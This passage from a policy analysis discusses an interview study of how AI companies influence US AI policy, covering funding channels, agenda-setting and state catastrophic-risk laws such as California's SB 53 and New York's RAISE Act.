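| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only real experts |
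| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said that AI companies did not yet make enough money from their products to care about this, and another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

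The agenda that the interviewees described included competition with China, economic growth and the supposed conflict between safety and innovation, and was not mainly about catastrophe. One AI ethics researcher said that companies drew attention away from surveillance, policing and war by keeping it on generated text and images. Some interviewees worried that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, could become the template for legislation.

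A former congressional staffer said that companies fund research by "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change sides. This is the selection effect that Abdalla and Abdalla describe. Companies also paid for posts in government, and the staffer thought that congressional offices with more technical experts were less likely to back the most extreme forms of regulation.

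These counts measure how many people thought a channel was important, not how much effect it had. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also covered only influence by companies. This matters because Open Philanthropy was paying for policy research in Washington too, and Wei was a fellow at the think tank RAND, which Matheny had led since 2022. Later work has extended the list of tactics. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes 27 patterns of corporate capture that researchers found in news coverage of global AI events.

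American states have since legislated on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). If company money turned the field towards responsible deployment before 2023, the effect did not last long enough to keep catastrophic risk out of the law. An incumbent designing a barrier to competition would not exempt small developers, as both laws do. But the leading laboratories already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws partly require what those companies were already doing, as the interviewees who worried about voluntary policies had expected.
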